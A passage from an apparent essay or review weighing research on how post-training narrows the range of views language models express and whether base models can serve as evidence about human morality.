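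Pock and colleagues are therefore right that the usual kinds of post-training take something away, mainly the spread of views that a model expresses without prompting, and sometimes how readily it expresses other views on request. Not all post-training has this effect. Sorensen and colleagues trained base models on many people's differing answers, and the trained models matched human answers at least as well as the base models did in 20 of 21 comparisons. Whether a developer *should* preserve the spread is a separate question. A chatbot that supported immigration in 60% of conversations and opposed it in the rest would match a divided public, but each user would hear only one side.

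### Base models as evidence about morality

Pock and colleagues' most modest proposal is that researchers could study base models to learn what human values are. Yu and colleagues do something like this when they take their five directions as evidence that morality has several separate foundations, and against the theory that morality is only about harm. I don't think the result is enough to support that conclusion. They found five directions after sorting the scenarios into five groups. A model could probably also distinguish scenarios about theft from scenarios about adultery, but that wouldn't make theft and adultery separate foundations of morality.

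Base models look more useful as a source of hypotheses. They are easy to question, they were trained on more moral argument than anyone could read, and they may connect values in ways that a researcher would not have thought of. But they reproduce people's views too imperfectly to replace a survey, and companies often don't let outsiders use the base versions of their best models. If a base model outputs that it's fine to help a friend spread fake news, the output may reflect a real norm of loyalty or be a mistake, and researchers would have to ask people to find out which.
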